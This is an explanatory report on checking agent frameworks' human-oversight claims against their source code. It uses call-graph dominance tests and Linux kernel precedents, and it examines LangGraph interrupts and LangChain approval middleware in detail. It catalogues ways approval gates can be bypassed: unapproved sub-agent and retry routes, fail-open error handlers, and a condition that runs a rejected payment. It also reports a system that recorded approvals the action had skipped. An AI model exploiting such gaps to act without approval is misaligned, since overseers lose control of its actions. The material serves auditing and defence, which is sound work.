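# Inspecting open-source agent frameworks to verify claims about human oversight

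## Agent frameworks and what their makers claim about human oversight

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a task. It can read files, run commands, search the web or send messages, and it keeps working from the results until it has something to give the user. The model alone only produces text. An agent framework is the software that connects it to the tools and runs it in a loop. Some frameworks are closed commercial products, while others, such as OpenAI's Codex CLI, are open source, so anyone can read their code. Codex CLI is a coding agent that programmers run on their own computers.

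Because a tool call can delete a file or send an email, the makers of agent frameworks usually describe how people stay in control. They write that a person approves important actions, that users can attach code that stops the agent, or that the agent plans before it changes anything. An oversight claim is a public statement that a person can review, approve, redirect or stop what an agent does. If the source code is open, outsiders can check the claim against it. How much they can verify this way depends on which parts of the agent are ordinary code and which are the model.

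### How a request passes through an agent

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows a request through Codex CLI step by step. The user asks for an architecture diagram in the project's README file. Codex CLI sends the model a longer prompt containing general instructions, a list of the available tools and the arguments each accepts, a description of what the agent may do without permission, the current folder, and finally the user's request.

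The model can return either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. In Bolin's example, it returns a call to the `shell` tool with a command that prints the README file. Nothing has happened on the user's computer yet. Codex CLI reads the request, runs the command, appends the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model may then return another tool call, perhaps to edit the file. The cycle ends when the model returns a message instead of a tool call. A single user request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

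Oversight depends on what the program does after it receives a tool call. It can run the call, refuse it, or wait for a person. Codex CLI's settings determine which it does. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the preset recommended for folders under version control lets the agent read files, edit them and run commands inside the working folder automatically. The agent needs approval to edit files elsewhere or to run commands that use the network. With those settings, the README job could finish without any approval prompts, which would be consistent with OpenAI's description.

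The model only proposes tool calls and ordinary code executes them, so reading the code can settle some questions. The step that turns a proposed call into an action is a conventional program with conditions and branches. A reader can find where it starts a shell command, whether a check comes first, and what happens if the call is rejected. Reading the code cannot show which calls the model will propose or how often, and the same request may produce different calls on different days.

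Bolin's account also shows that Codex CLI's sandbox, which restricts the files and networks a command can reach, applies only to its own shell tool. The model can also use a web search tool provided by OpenAI's model interface, and tools from outside servers that the user has connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for plugging tools into agents. Servers connected through MCP have to enforce their own limits. An auditor who has checked the shell tool must therefore list the other routes to the outside world before saying anything about the agent as a whole.

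### Libraries and harnesses

The term "agent framework" covers two kinds of software. A library, such as LangGraph from the company LangChain, is code that developers import to build their own agents. A harness, such as Codex CLI or Anthropic's Claude Code, is an agent program that is ready to run. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven coding harnesses, reserves "framework" for libraries and describes a harness as something the developer works inside. It also notes that usage is loose.

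An oversight claim about a library concerns what a developer can build with it. LangChain, for instance, offers an approval component, but the developer has to add it to the agent, list the tools it should cover, and set up storage so that a paused run can resume. An inspector can confirm from LangChain's code that the component works as described, but needs a product's own code to check whether that product uses it. The maker of a harness has already made most of these choices, so the repository contains the defaults as well as the mechanism, though the user's settings can still change those defaults.

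Across roughly four million lines of code, Barbaste and colleagues found that none of the eleven harnesses has a runtime that imports a general-purpose library such as LangChain, LangGraph or AutoGen. Each runs on a loop that its developers wrote themselves. A sound approval check in LangGraph is therefore no evidence about Codex CLI, and each program needs its own inspection. The boundary between libraries and harnesses is becoming less clear, however. Harness makers now publish their programs as components for other developers to import, and LangChain ships a harness, Deep Agents, that is built on LangGraph, so a check of Deep Agents has to cover LangGraph as well.

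Claude Code is a good source of examples because Anthropic documents its controls in unusual detail, but Anthropic has not published the source code as an open project. Barbaste and colleagues worked from a snapshot in circulation. Outsiders can check OpenAI's statements about Codex CLI against an official public repository, but they have no such repository for checking Anthropic's statements about Claude Code.

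### Three kinds of oversight claim

The most direct claim is that a person approves what the agent does. LangChain writes that its approval component "lets you add human oversight to agent tool calls". This wording is accurate because the oversight is optional, and a buyer would be wrong to take it to mean that every agent built with LangChain has it. When the model proposes a call to a tool the developer has listed, the component pauses the run, saves its state and waits for a decision. In LangChain's own example, calls that write a file or run a database command wait for review, while a call that reads data runs immediately. The claim covers only the tools on the developer's list, and approval designs differ a good deal in which calls they include.

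Makers also claim that lifecycle hooks can intervene. A hook is code that the user supplies and the framework runs at a named moment, such as just before a tool call. Anthropic tells Claude Code users they can use hooks to "block commands before they execute". Claude Code passes the hook a description of the event, which the hook can inspect and return a decision on, according to Anthropic's reference documentation. No person has to be present, because the hook applies a rule that somebody wrote earlier. Its value as oversight therefore depends on that rule and on which hook events the framework provides.

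The claim that the agent plans first comes in stronger and weaker forms. *What is Plan mode?*, from the open-source coding assistant Continue, describes a strong one, in which the mode gives the agent read-only access to the code by filtering the list of available tools. An inspector can easily test this by checking which tools remain on the list. Continue says the mode also works with all MCP tools, so the inspector must also check whether any of those can make changes.

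Codex CLI gives the model a weaker feature with a similar name, a tool called `update_plan`. The definition that Bolin reproduces has one field for the plan and one for an explanation. Nothing in it requires a person's approval or blocks later calls. OpenAI directs users to a separate read-only permission setting if they want to plan without making changes. Each framework's plan mode therefore needs to be checked individually.

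### Controls in code and instructions to the model

A developer can implement any of these controls as a check in the program, which runs regardless of what the model outputs, or as an instruction in the prompt. Both can produce the same behavior, such as the agent stopping to ask before it deletes a file. But the instruction can fail if the model overlooks it, misreads it or gives more weight to something else.

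Anthropic distinguishes between instructions and enforced rules in Claude Code. Users can write project instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, which the model reads at the start of each session. Anthropic describes such files as "context, not enforced configuration", and warns that the model follows long files less well and may choose arbitrarily between two conflicting instructions. Permission rules, it says, are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". If a team wants no agent to run shell commands, a line in CLAUDE.md makes such commands less likely, whereas a rule that denies the shell tool hides it from the model and prevents the program from running it.

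Codex CLI both instructs the model about permissions and enforces limits on what it can do. Bolin explains that every conversation begins with a message to the model that describes the sandbox and when to ask the user for permission. The text comes from Markdown files in the repository, and Codex CLI sends a new version if the user changes the approval mode partway through. Separately, the operating system enforces the sandbox, whether or not the model follows the message. A search of the repository for "approval" is likely to find both the instructions and the enforcement code, but only the code that runs the command is evidence of enforcement.

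*What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) defines an agent harness by four conditions: a loop, an interface to tools, management of what the model sees, and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. Macedo considers a system that fails the last condition a demonstration without any guarantee. The bar is low, since a single limit on the number of steps might meet that condition, but the test rightly directs attention to controls that work even when the model does not follow instructions.

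A dependable control must be enforced in code, but that is not always enough. In Claude Code, a permission rule for shell commands compares the text of the command with a pattern, and Anthropic states that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program it names. The company recommends sandboxing when the restriction must hold however the command is written. An auditor should therefore record what a rule compares, as well as that it exists.

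An enforced approval step also does not always involve a person. Codex sends approval requests to the user by default, but other settings send eligible requests to a reviewer agent or turn approval prompts off. Claude Code's "auto mode" similarly has a second model review actions in the user's place, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In these reviewer configurations, the code can guarantee that a review happens, but a model decides whether to approve the action. The statement "risky actions require approval" may be true of all these configurations, so a useful oversight claim specifies who approves and under which settings.

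### Who relies on these claims

Users are the first to rely on these claims, often without reading them. A person who sees an approval prompt tends to assume that the program will show one whenever it matters. The University of Vermont's guidance, *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, tries to correct such assumptions by warning that Claude Code comes with no file restrictions configured, so after an approval the agent can reach protected university data or authentication keys on the same computer. It identifies overestimating what the built-in sandbox restricts as the most common mistake.

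Buyers have a similar need on a larger scale. In an account of how it runs Codex internally, OpenAI says security teams have to govern what agents can access, when they need human approval, which systems they can interact with, and what records exist to explain their behavior. A purchasing team will usually start with the vendor's documentation on these points. If the documentation is wrong, or describes an option that nobody has switched on, the organization has accepted a risk it does not know about.

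Regulators are the third group. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use, including by understanding their limits, overriding their output, and intervening or stopping them safely. Under amendments that the European Union adopted in July 2026, this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI connected with products covered by the EU safety legislation in Annex I.

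The duty in Article 14 arises when somebody builds or supplies a high-risk system, possibly with an agent framework inside it, so a framework is not covered merely because it is a framework. The system's provider must draw up technical documentation that demonstrates compliance. The EU's AI Office can order access and explanations for the systems it supervises directly. Spain's supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a guideline on the human oversight requirement.

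The Act generally requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. It exempts suppliers who offer tools or components, other than general-purpose AI models, to the public under a free and open-source licence. A company that builds a high-risk system on an open-source library may therefore have no contractual right to an explanation of how the library's approval step works, and would have to find out from the public documentation and source code.

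## Turning a claim into something the code can confirm or refute

"A person approves every dangerous action" is a typical oversight claim, but nobody can check it in that form because it does not specify the actions, and "approves" could mean a prompt in the terminal, a setting that someone chose last month, or a sentence in the model's instructions. An auditor has to rewrite the claim until each part corresponds to something in the source code.

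The auditor first lists the actions that count as dangerous, such as deleting a file, sending an email or running a shell command. For each action, the auditor finds the function that performs it, meaning the last piece of the program's own code before the side effect. The auditor also finds the check, which is the code that waits for a person's answer. The claim then becomes the condition that every route to that function passes through the check and continues only if the person agreed.

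A single route to a dangerous action that skips the check refutes the rewritten claim, but to confirm it the auditor has to account for every route. The auditor should list the dangerous actions before reading the code, to avoid defining "dangerous" as whatever the check happens to cover. With LangChain's approval component, for example, "every listed tool waits for approval" can be true even if the email tool is missing from the developer's list.

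### Complete mediation

Computer security calls this condition complete mediation. The idea goes back at least to James Anderson's 1972 report for the US Air Force, which described a "reference monitor", a component that decides whether a program may use a given resource. Anderson required the monitor to run on every access, be tamperproof, and be small enough to analyze and test thoroughly. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made complete mediation one of their design principles in a 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They also advised suspicion of systems that reuse the result of an earlier check to save time, because the permission may have changed.

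All of Anderson's requirements apply to an approval step. If the agent can edit the file that stores its approval rules, it can tamper with the check even if the check runs every time. If the approval logic is spread over forty tools, an auditor has to read all forty and may miss one.

The natural place for a single check is after the framework receives a tool call from the model and before it acts on it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) recommends complete mediation at that point. Ordinary code would compare each proposed action and its arguments with a policy stored outside the conversation, and would fail closed, blocking the action if the check itself broke. The paper audited the default code paths in LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the payment company Stripe's agent toolkit. All of them leave authorization to the developer who builds the product, so any check is in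 the product's own code.

### Deleting the approval step and searching again

To test the condition, the auditor can draw the program as a call graph. Each function is a node, and an arrow runs from one function to another if the first contains a call to the second. The program starts at an entry node, often called `main`. A path is a chain of arrows.

The approval node *g* dominates the action node *a* if every path from the entry node *s* to *a* contains *g*. Checking this does not require listing all the paths, which could be endless in a program with loops. The procedure is short:

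1. Confirm that the search described in step 3 can reach the action in the complete graph. If it cannot, the graph is missing arrows and the test would pass for the wrong reason.
2. Delete the approval node and every arrow attached to it.
3. Start at the entry node and follow the remaining arrows, marking each function on arrival, until there are no new functions to mark.
4. If the search marked the action, a route without approval exists. If it did not, the approval node dominates the action.

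*g* dominates *a* exactly when *a* is not in Reach(*G* − *g*, *s*), the set of nodes that the search can reach from *s* after *g* is deleted. Deleting *g* removes only the paths that contain it, so any remaining path from *s* to *a* avoids approval. The search visits each node and arrow at most once, so it is fast even on large programs. If a program has several approval functions, the auditor deletes them all together, because a path needs to contain only one of them. The auditor then has to confirm that each function requests approval for the right action.

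A call graph doesn't show the order of events inside a function. If the approval function itself calls the code that runs the tool, the auditor still has to read the function and confirm that the question comes before that call. In many other programs, the approval function returns yes or no, and its caller then runs the tool. The approval function is then not on the call path to the action, so the search would report a failure even though the program is good. The auditor needs a control-flow graph for these programs, whose nodes are the program's individual steps and whose arrows show which step can follow which. The same procedure works on this graph if the auditor deletes the branch taken after a yes.

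*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly et al., 2026) automates this test for agents that developers define as an explicit graph of steps. Its tool extracts the graph from LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen or Google's Agent Development Kit, removes every node that represents a person, and reports any sensitive tool that is still reachable. It also offers a much weaker test, which passes if the graph contains a human node anywhere. An agent can pass this weaker test even if most of its dangerous actions bypass human review.

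Of 18 workflows that Xavier and colleagues wrote themselves, 55 percent violated a policy requiring a human gate. The researchers present the set as a benchmark for such tools, so the figure does not estimate how common the fault is in real products. In the extraction step for LangGraph, the tool identifies human-review nodes partly by their names, so an auditor should open each one to confirm that it waits for a person.

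### A toy agent with ten functions

Suppose a small agent can read and delete files, and its documentation states that a person approves every deletion. It has ten functions.

| Function | What it does | What it calls |
|---|---|---|
| `main` | Starts the program | `agent_loop` |
| `agent_loop` | Sends the conversation to the model and acts on the reply | `ask_model`, `dispatch`, `retry` |
| `ask_model` | Returns the model's reply | nothing |
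| `dispatch` | Picks a route for each tool call | `read_file`, `approve_and_run`, `subagent_loop` |
| `read_file` | Reads a file | nothing |
| `approve_and_run` | Shows the call to a person and continues after a yes | `run_tool` |
| `run_tool` | Carries out a call that changes files | `delete_file` |
| `retry` | Repeats a call that timed out | `run_tool` |
| `subagent_loop` | Runs a second agent on part of the task | `ask_model`, `run_tool` |
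| `delete_file` | Deletes a file | nothing |

Someone who asks the agent to delete a file will see an approval prompt. The call goes from `main` through `agent_loop`, `dispatch`, `approve_and_run` and `run_tool` to `delete_file`. Someone who read only `dispatch` would also conclude that the documentation is right.

Next, the auditor deletes `approve_and_run` and searches from `main`. The search reaches `agent_loop`, and from there `ask_model`, `dispatch` and `retry`. `retry` leads to `run_tool`, which leads to `delete_file`, so `approve_and_run` does not dominate the deletion on this graph. A simple search may return only one surviving path, so the auditor should also list every remaining caller of `run_tool`. There are two, `retry` and `subagent_loop`, and the search can reach both.

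The path through the sub-agent clearly refutes the claim, because the second agent can request a deletion that no person has seen and `run_tool` will carry it out. The retry path is arguable. It repeats an earlier call, and if a person approved that call, the maker could say the approval covers the second attempt too. The graph doesn't show whether `retry` can hold only approved calls or whether it repeats them with identical arguments, so the auditor has to read its code. Saltzer and Schroeder's caution about remembered checks also applies, since a different file may have the same name by the time of the retry.

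A developer could repair the agent by having `retry` call `approve_and_run` and having `subagent_loop` send its tool calls to `dispatch`. After the deletion, the search would then mark seven functions and stop without reaching `run_tool` or `delete_file`. The repair creates a loop between `dispatch` and `subagent_loop`, but the search still ends because it never visits a node twice.

This test could still miss one fault. If `approve_and_run` cannot display its prompt, catches the error and calls `run_tool` anyway, the call graph looks the same and the approval function still dominates the call to `delete_file`. To detect the fault, the auditor splits the function into its possible outcomes, such as "the person agreed" and "the prompt failed", and removes only the first from the graph. If the search can then reach `delete_file`, the approval step fails open. The auditor must also confirm that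 the action the program finally runs is the one the person approved. *From Approval to Execution* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a check on every path does not guarantee this.

### The precedent in the Linux kernel

Operating-system researchers worked on this problem two decades before today's agent frameworks. Linux Security Modules (LSM) is a set of authorization hooks in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Before the kernel performs a sensitive operation, it calls a hook, and a security module chosen by the system's administrator can refuse the operation. Developers had placed the hooks throughout the kernel's code by hand, so they could easily have forgotten one. In *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002) used static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it, to check the placement.

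"Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement" starts with a list of the types of data that need protection, including files, sockets, running tasks and shared memory. It defines complete mediation as running some Linux Security Modules (LSM) hook on an object before any operation uses it. Complete authorization requires the hooks on the path to check the particular permissions that the operation needs. The same distinction applies to agents, so a prompt asking whether the agent may read a folder should not count as approval for deleting its contents.

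The team used CQUAL, a tool that lets programmers label the variables in a C program and reports where the labels conflict. Every protected object started out as "unchecked", and a hook changed its label to "checked". Functions that performed sensitive operations accepted only checked objects. If any chain of calls could carry an object from its origin to such a function without passing through a hook, CQUAL reported an error. The kernel had too many objects to label by hand, so the team labeled them with a modified compiler and scripts. A separate analysis covered functions that contained both the hook and the operation, where the order of the two mattered.

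The team ran this on four parts of Linux 2.4.9 and got 524 errors, 431 of them in the networking code. Most were false alarms. Many came from functions that needed no authorization because they only initialized an object or counted how many parts of the kernel were using it. The team identified these functions by hand and excluded them, which left 126 errors. The computation took about 40 minutes on a 667 MHz machine, but sorting the reports was laborious, and it will probably be laborious in a similar search on an agent.

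At least one error was an exploitable flaw. In the file-locking code, the hook checked a file, but a later function looked the file up again before locking it, and the second lookup could return a different file. Kernel developers adopted a fix. Zhang and colleagues argue that running ordinary programs would probably not have exposed the flaw, because they do not swap files between the two lookups. *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang, 2002) describes run-time tools that the same team had also built. Those tools found some misplaced hooks, but could examine only the code that the test programs ran.

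Another error led to a change in the documentation. Once a process had mapped a file into memory, it could keep reading the file after its permissions changed, because no hook ran on each read. The LSM developers explained that the check on each read was optional and not meant for mapped files, and they documented the exception. The maker of an agent framework can likewise answer an audit by narrowing the claim, which is legitimate as long as users learn about the change.

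The Linux study did not prove that the remaining hooks were complete. It left out global variables, which made up less than 2 percent of the protected objects, and there was one known way its labels could hide a real error.

*PeX* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2019), a later tool, uses domination directly. It starts from known permission checks in Linux and finds the function calls that each check dominates. It treats the called functions as probably sensitive, then examines every other path from user programs to those functions for the same check. It reported 36 errors in Linux 4.18.5, and kernel developers confirmed 14. In one case, two system calls led to the same function for reading a symbolic link, but only one ran the hook meant for that operation.

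Comparing the routes to a function is useful when a developer publishes no list of dangerous actions. If the developer put an approval step before the function on one route, they presumably thought the function needed it. A second route that reaches the same function without that step therefore needs an explanation, whatever the developer promises in the documentation.

### Where the search breaks down

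Errors in the graph cause errors in the search. An incorrect arrow produces a false alarm, which an auditor can dismiss after reading the code. A missing arrow is worse, because the search can then miss a route that exists. Call-graph tools do miss arrows, and *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (2026) investigates why in three Java tools, drawing on a suite of 112 small programs that each use a language feature known to cause trouble.

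The usual cause of a gap in a call graph is a call whose target the program selects while running. Linux 4.18.5 contains about 115,000 such calls, and the analysis tool PeX could resolve between 86 and 92 percent of them, depending on the kernel's configuration. An agent has far fewer, but one of them is at the most important point, where the framework runs a tool. The model returns the tool's name as text, and the framework looks it up in a table to find the function to run. A call graph drawn from source code may show no arrow from this lookup to any function, so the auditor should add one to every function that can appear in the table.

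The tool table may also change during a run. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, compared 13 open-source coding agents and found that six fix their list of tools at startup. Codex CLI rebuilds its list before every request to the model. Google's Gemini CLI can run an outside program that supplies more tool definitions, and the coding agent Cline can connect to or disconnect from MCP servers during a session. Nobody can compile a complete list of tools for these agents from the repository alone.

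An auditor can establish whether the approval step comes before or after the framework looks up the tool. If every call passes through approval before the lookup, the step also covers tools added later. If each tool has to request approval itself, the auditor needs to inspect every new tool separately. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) analyzes MCP servers tool by tool. Its analysis finds the function behind each tool, including tools that a server registers indirectly, and traces the paths from that function to find where the code enforces authorization.

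When an agent calls a plug-in, the graph ends at the request that leaves the program, because the rest of the code is on an outside server. An auditor can confirm that approval comes before the request but cannot tell what the server does with it. A plug-in called `search_notes`, for example, might also edit the notes. A plug-in therefore belongs on the list of dangerous actions unless the auditor has read its code too.

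A shell tool causes a different problem, because one function can perform many different actions. In Rombaut's study, the agent mini-swe-agent reads, searches, edits and executes code with a single tool that runs shell commands. If a developer added an unapproved shell tool to the repaired toy agent, the search would still correctly report that approval dominates `delete_file`, but the result would be useless because a shell command can also delete files. *Metis* (2026) concludes more generally that a gate has to report which routes to an effect it covers, because tools with the same effect may pass through different checks.

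An auditor should therefore classify tools by what they can do, and treat a shell tool as capable of every action on the list. If an agent asks for approval of only some commands, the search can show that the program inspects each command before running it, but not that its rules sort the commands correctly. As with Claude Code's permission rules, a dependable limit has to come from a sandbox.

Even a correct graph shows only what the program could do. *AgentLens* (2026) points out that static analysis cannot determine whether the model's planning will ever lead to a particular tool, or whether a permission check would block the call at run time. Whether the model would ever call the tool matters less here than in a search for security flaws, because a claim about every dangerous action also covers calls the model rarely makes. But a surviving path may contain another check that the auditor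 did not recognize, so somebody has to read each path before calling it a failure.

Automated scanners do not replace this reading. *Agent Audit* (2026) describes a scanner for Python agents that detected 40 of 42 known vulnerabilities in a benchmark of 22 samples, with six false positives. When *AgentLens* evaluated the same scanner on Langflow, an open-source program for building agents, it found no vulnerabilities that validation confirmed. Scanners also differ in what they check. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) surveys tools that variously check the structure of workflows, the effects of tools, the use of sandboxes and the leakage of private data, among other properties. A scan that finds no problems is evidence for an oversight claim only if the scanner tested the routes to the action.

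### Reading the code so that others can check

Since no tool draws a complete graph of an agent, a person has to trace at least part of it by hand. The result is of little use if nobody else can repeat it. Rombaut developed a reading procedure to classify the designs of coding agents, and with small changes it also works for auditing oversight claims.

Each analysis refers to a pinned commit, one exact version of the source code. The version-control system Git gives every commit an identifier that anyone can use to retrieve the same files. Several of the agents were changing while Rombaut studied them, so without the pin, a reference to line 200 of a file could soon lead to unrelated code.

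The reading starts by tracing the main loop's call chain from the point where the agent begins work, through the request to the model, to the execution of tools. Tracing by hand covers agents that a graph extractor such as Agentproof cannot process, and only one of the 13 builds its main loop as a compiled graph. An oversight audit should then add a backward trace, which starts from the function that performs the action and looks up all its callers. The forward trace tends to follow the normal route, where the approval step is, while the backward trace would lead a reader to `retry` and `subagent_loop` in the toy agent.

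Rombaut records each finding on three levels. The observation describes what the code does. The classification assigns that behavior to a category and justifies the choice. The evidence gives the file and line number at the pinned commit. For Codex CLI, the observation is that a function called `built_tools()` runs for every request to the model, the classification is that the tool list changes dynamically, and the evidence is a range of lines in the file `codex.rs`. For the toy agent before its repair, the record might look like this:

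| Observation | Classification | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| `subagent_loop` calls `run_tool` directly | Refutes the claim, since no person has seen the call | `subagent.py`, line 41 |
| `retry` calls `run_tool` directly | Unclear, since a person may have approved the first attempt | `loop.py`, line 88 |

The separation is useful in a dispute. The maker of the toy agent could accept both observations but contest the second classification, and the argument would then be about what "approves every deletion" means. Where the source code was ambiguous, Rombaut recorded the uncertainty instead of forcing a classification. If an agent lacked a feature, Rombaut recorded its absence, so that readers could tell a missing feature from one that nobody had looked for.

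Rombaut used AI coding assistants extensively to navigate the code, trace calls and summarize unfamiliar programs, then checked every observation they generated against the source. This is a sensible way to audit a large repository, because a false observation is easy to catch when it cites a file and line number. Checking observations won't reveal a route that the assistant overlooked, which is another reason to search backward from the action. Rombaut acknowledges that having one person do all the analysis is a weakness. For an audit with consequences, a second reader should classify the same observations independently.

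### An approval queue that failed its author's audit

The people who build a control can be wrong about it too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes building a queue for decisions that an agent was not permitted to make. The agent could prepare an action, but the program was supposed to stop there until a person decided. An audit found ways around the queue. Some scripts failed open when a component they needed was missing, and some commands were executed without the required validation. The system could report that an approval existed even though the action had bypassed the person.

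The two faults need different tests. If a command can reach execution without validation, the validation does not dominate execution, and the deletion search would find the fault if the graph included the code that assembles the commands. The scripts that failed open are harder to detect because the check may be on every path and still let the action through when it breaks. An auditor has to read every exit from the approval code, including those for a refusal, a timeout, an error and a missing component, and note which lead to the action.

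Jarmak reports a similar fault in another project, where a hook was meant to block code changes until the agent had reproduced the bug it was fixing. The hook stopped enforcing this rule when a required program was missing from the computer. Its developer would not notice the fault on a machine with that program installed. The source code can reveal such a branch, but whether a given installation will take it depends on what else is on that computer.

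These are one engineer's accounts of their own systems. They do not include a count of the faulty routes or of any actions that got past the gates, and Jarmak does not offer them as an estimate of how often gates fail. They are still good evidence that even a carefully designed gate needs its paths traced, since the queue existed to reserve decisions for a person and its author had full access to the code. Besides reading the code, Jarmak recommends disabling each component that a gate depends on in a contained environment and confirming that a rejected action cannot run by any route.

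## How approval steps work in code

An approval step can be on every route to an action and still give a reviewer little control, because much depends on settings that a call graph does not show. An auditor can ask five questions about any design: which tool calls wait for a decision, what happens to a tool that nobody listed, who decides, what the program does if nobody is there to answer, and what happens when the run starts again after the answer. The answers differ considerably between frameworks with almost identical descriptions of their approval steps.

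### LangGraph's interrupt

LangGraph represents an agent as a graph of steps, called nodes, each of which is an ordinary function. Its basic means of asking a person is a function called `interrupt`. Suppose a node deletes a customer's record, and the developer has placed an interrupt just before the deletion. LangChain describes what happens in its guide to interrupts:

1. The node calls `interrupt` with a question, such as "Delete record 812?". The function raises a special exception, a signal that stops the node at that line.
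2. LangGraph catches the exception and saves the state of the run, using a storage component called a checkpointer. It files the state under a thread ID.
3. LangGraph returns the question to the program that started the run, which can show it to somebody.
4. The run waits, with no time limit.
5. The program starts the graph again with the same thread ID and the answer.
6. LangGraph runs the node again from its first line. This time `interrupt` returns the answer instead of stopping, and the node continues to the code after it.

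Because the node restarts from the beginning after someone answers, any code before the interrupt runs at least twice. If the node emails the customer before it asks about the deletion, one email goes out before anybody has decided and another goes out after the answer. LangChain advises developers to put side effects after the interrupt or in a separate node. An auditor should list every side effect between the start of the node and the interrupt, since these happen without approval. When a node calls a smaller graph that contains the interrupt, the calling node restarts too, so the auditor also has to read the calling node's code.

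In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a post on LangChain's user forum, Anthony reported that log lines were duplicated after every resume and that some nodes did preparatory work that was supposed to run only once. The reply explained that the repetition is intended and that a node has no supported way to detect that it is resuming. Two identical lines in such logs may therefore belong to one request.

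The exception in step 1 creates another risk, because a general error handler around the `interrupt` call can catch it before LangGraph does. The question then never reaches the outside program, and whatever the handler does next happens without an answer. LangChain warns developers against wrapping `interrupt` this way. A call graph would still show the approval call on the path, so an auditor has to look for error handlers around each interrupt and read the code that follows them.

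If a node contains several interrupts, LangGraph matches answers to questions by their order. For example, a node might ask whether to issue a refund and then whether to close the account. If the node skips the first question when it reruns because a condition has changed, LangGraph applies the refund answer to the account question. The questions must therefore come in the same order on every run.

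An auditor also needs to know which answers the code treats as approval. LangGraph passes the answer to the node unchecked unless the developer defines the expected type, an option added in version 1.2.12. In Python, any non-empty text counts as true, so a node that only tests whether the answer is true would treat "no" as approval. Developers can also describe the expected answer in JSON Schema, a standard format, but LangGraph only sends that description to the calling program and does not enforce it.

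The mechanism does not identify who answered. The calling program supplies the answer, which may come from a manager's click or from a line of code that always sends "true", so the auditor has to trace it to its origin. For companies that handle approvals in a separate system, LangChain advises treating the resume value only as a sign that the operator has returned, and looking up the decision in that system.

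Because the wait is unlimited, the action does not happen in an unattended run unless code answers automatically. The facts behind the request may change during a long wait, so LangChain recommends reading prices, inventory and policies again before acting. If the node fails after the side effect but before it finishes, a retry can repeat the side effect, so one approval can lead to two actions.

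LangGraph also has static breakpoints, which pause before or after a node runs. A program resumes from one with empty input, so the node receives no approval or rejection to act on. LangChain recommends them for debugging, not for human review, and an auditor should not count them as approval steps.

### LangChain's approval middleware

LangChain's approval component, `HumanInTheLoopMiddleware`, saves developers from placing interrupts by hand. Middleware is code that a framework runs around its calls to the model and to tools. The developer supplies a map called `interrupt_on`, which pairs tool names with settings. `True` sends every call to that tool for review, `False` lets every call run without review, and a more detailed entry specifies which decisions a reviewer may make.

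In LangChain's *HumanInTheLoopMiddleware*, a tool with no configuration entry is "auto-approved by default". Deep Agents includes this middleware only if the developer passes `interrupt_on`, according to LangChain's description of the harness's components.

A reviewer can approve a tool call, edit its arguments, reject it, or respond. Responding is for tools that ask a person a question, and the response becomes the tool's result. LangChain warns against using it to refuse an action, because the model would receive the refusal as a successful result and the agent might carry on as if the action had happened.

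The middleware can pause in two ways. In batched mode, the default, it pauses after the model has replied and before any tool runs. It puts all the proposed calls that need review into a single interrupt and waits. The reviewing program must return a list of decisions in the same order as the calls. In version 1.2.11 of the JavaScript package, LangChain's code raises an error if the number of decisions is wrong, but it cannot detect decisions in the wrong order. A misordered list would apply an approval to the wrong call, so an auditor should check how the review screen builds the list.

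LangChain introduced per-call mode in version 1.4.6 and recommends it for new agents. In this mode, each tool call pauses separately as it starts. Each interrupt has its own ID, and the reviewer's answer refers to that ID, so the order of answers no longer matters. LangGraph checks the answer against the permitted decisions before saving it. A reviewer's edit cannot change which tool is called, whereas the JavaScript code for batched mode accepts any tool name in an edit.

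The choice of mode also affects tools that do not need review. In LangChain's example, the file write and the database command need approval but the data read does not. The read runs immediately in per-call mode, but in batched mode it waits with the others, as LangChain explained in the commit message for an early version. If somebody has left a dangerous tool off the approval list, only batched mode delays it while the reviewer considers the rest of the turn.

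LangChain documents a hazard in per-call mode. If a program sends several answers together and one is invalid, the tools for the valid answers may already have run even though their requests still appear as pending. Answering those requests again would run the tools twice. An auditor should check that the program validates all the answers first or sends them one at a time. The approval component's position among other middleware also matters, particularly if any of that middleware retries failed calls.

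Rejecting a call stops that call but does not prohibit the action for the rest of the run. After a rejection, Deep Agents by default sends the model a message saying that the tool did not run and instructing it not to try the same call again unless the user asks, according to LangChain's guide to the harness. The framework does not enforce that instruction, but it will normally pause again if the model makes another call to a listed tool.

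### A condition that can cancel a rejection

Since version 1.3.3, a developer can attach a condition to a tool so that only some calls need review. The condition is a function called `when`. A proposed call pauses if the function returns "true" and runs if it returns "false". LangChain's example asks for approval only when the agent tries to delete a file under `/etc`, which holds system settings.

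The middleware evaluates the condition before pausing and again on resuming, because the interrupted code starts over. If the condition returns "false" the second time, the middleware ignores the reviewer's answer and runs the tool. LangChain states that this happens "even if they rejected it".

Suppose an agent must get approval for payments while an account is marked as under investigation. The model proposes a payment, the approval condition finds the mark and returns "true", and the run pauses. A reviewer rejects the payment. Before the program resumes, a colleague closes the investigation and removes the mark. When the program resumes, it checks the condition again, gets "false", and sends the payment despite the rejection.

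Batched mode catches some of these changes. If the condition changes for only some of the calls under review, the decisions no longer match the calls and the middleware raises an error. If it changes for all of them, as any change does in a batch with a single call, there is no mismatch to detect.

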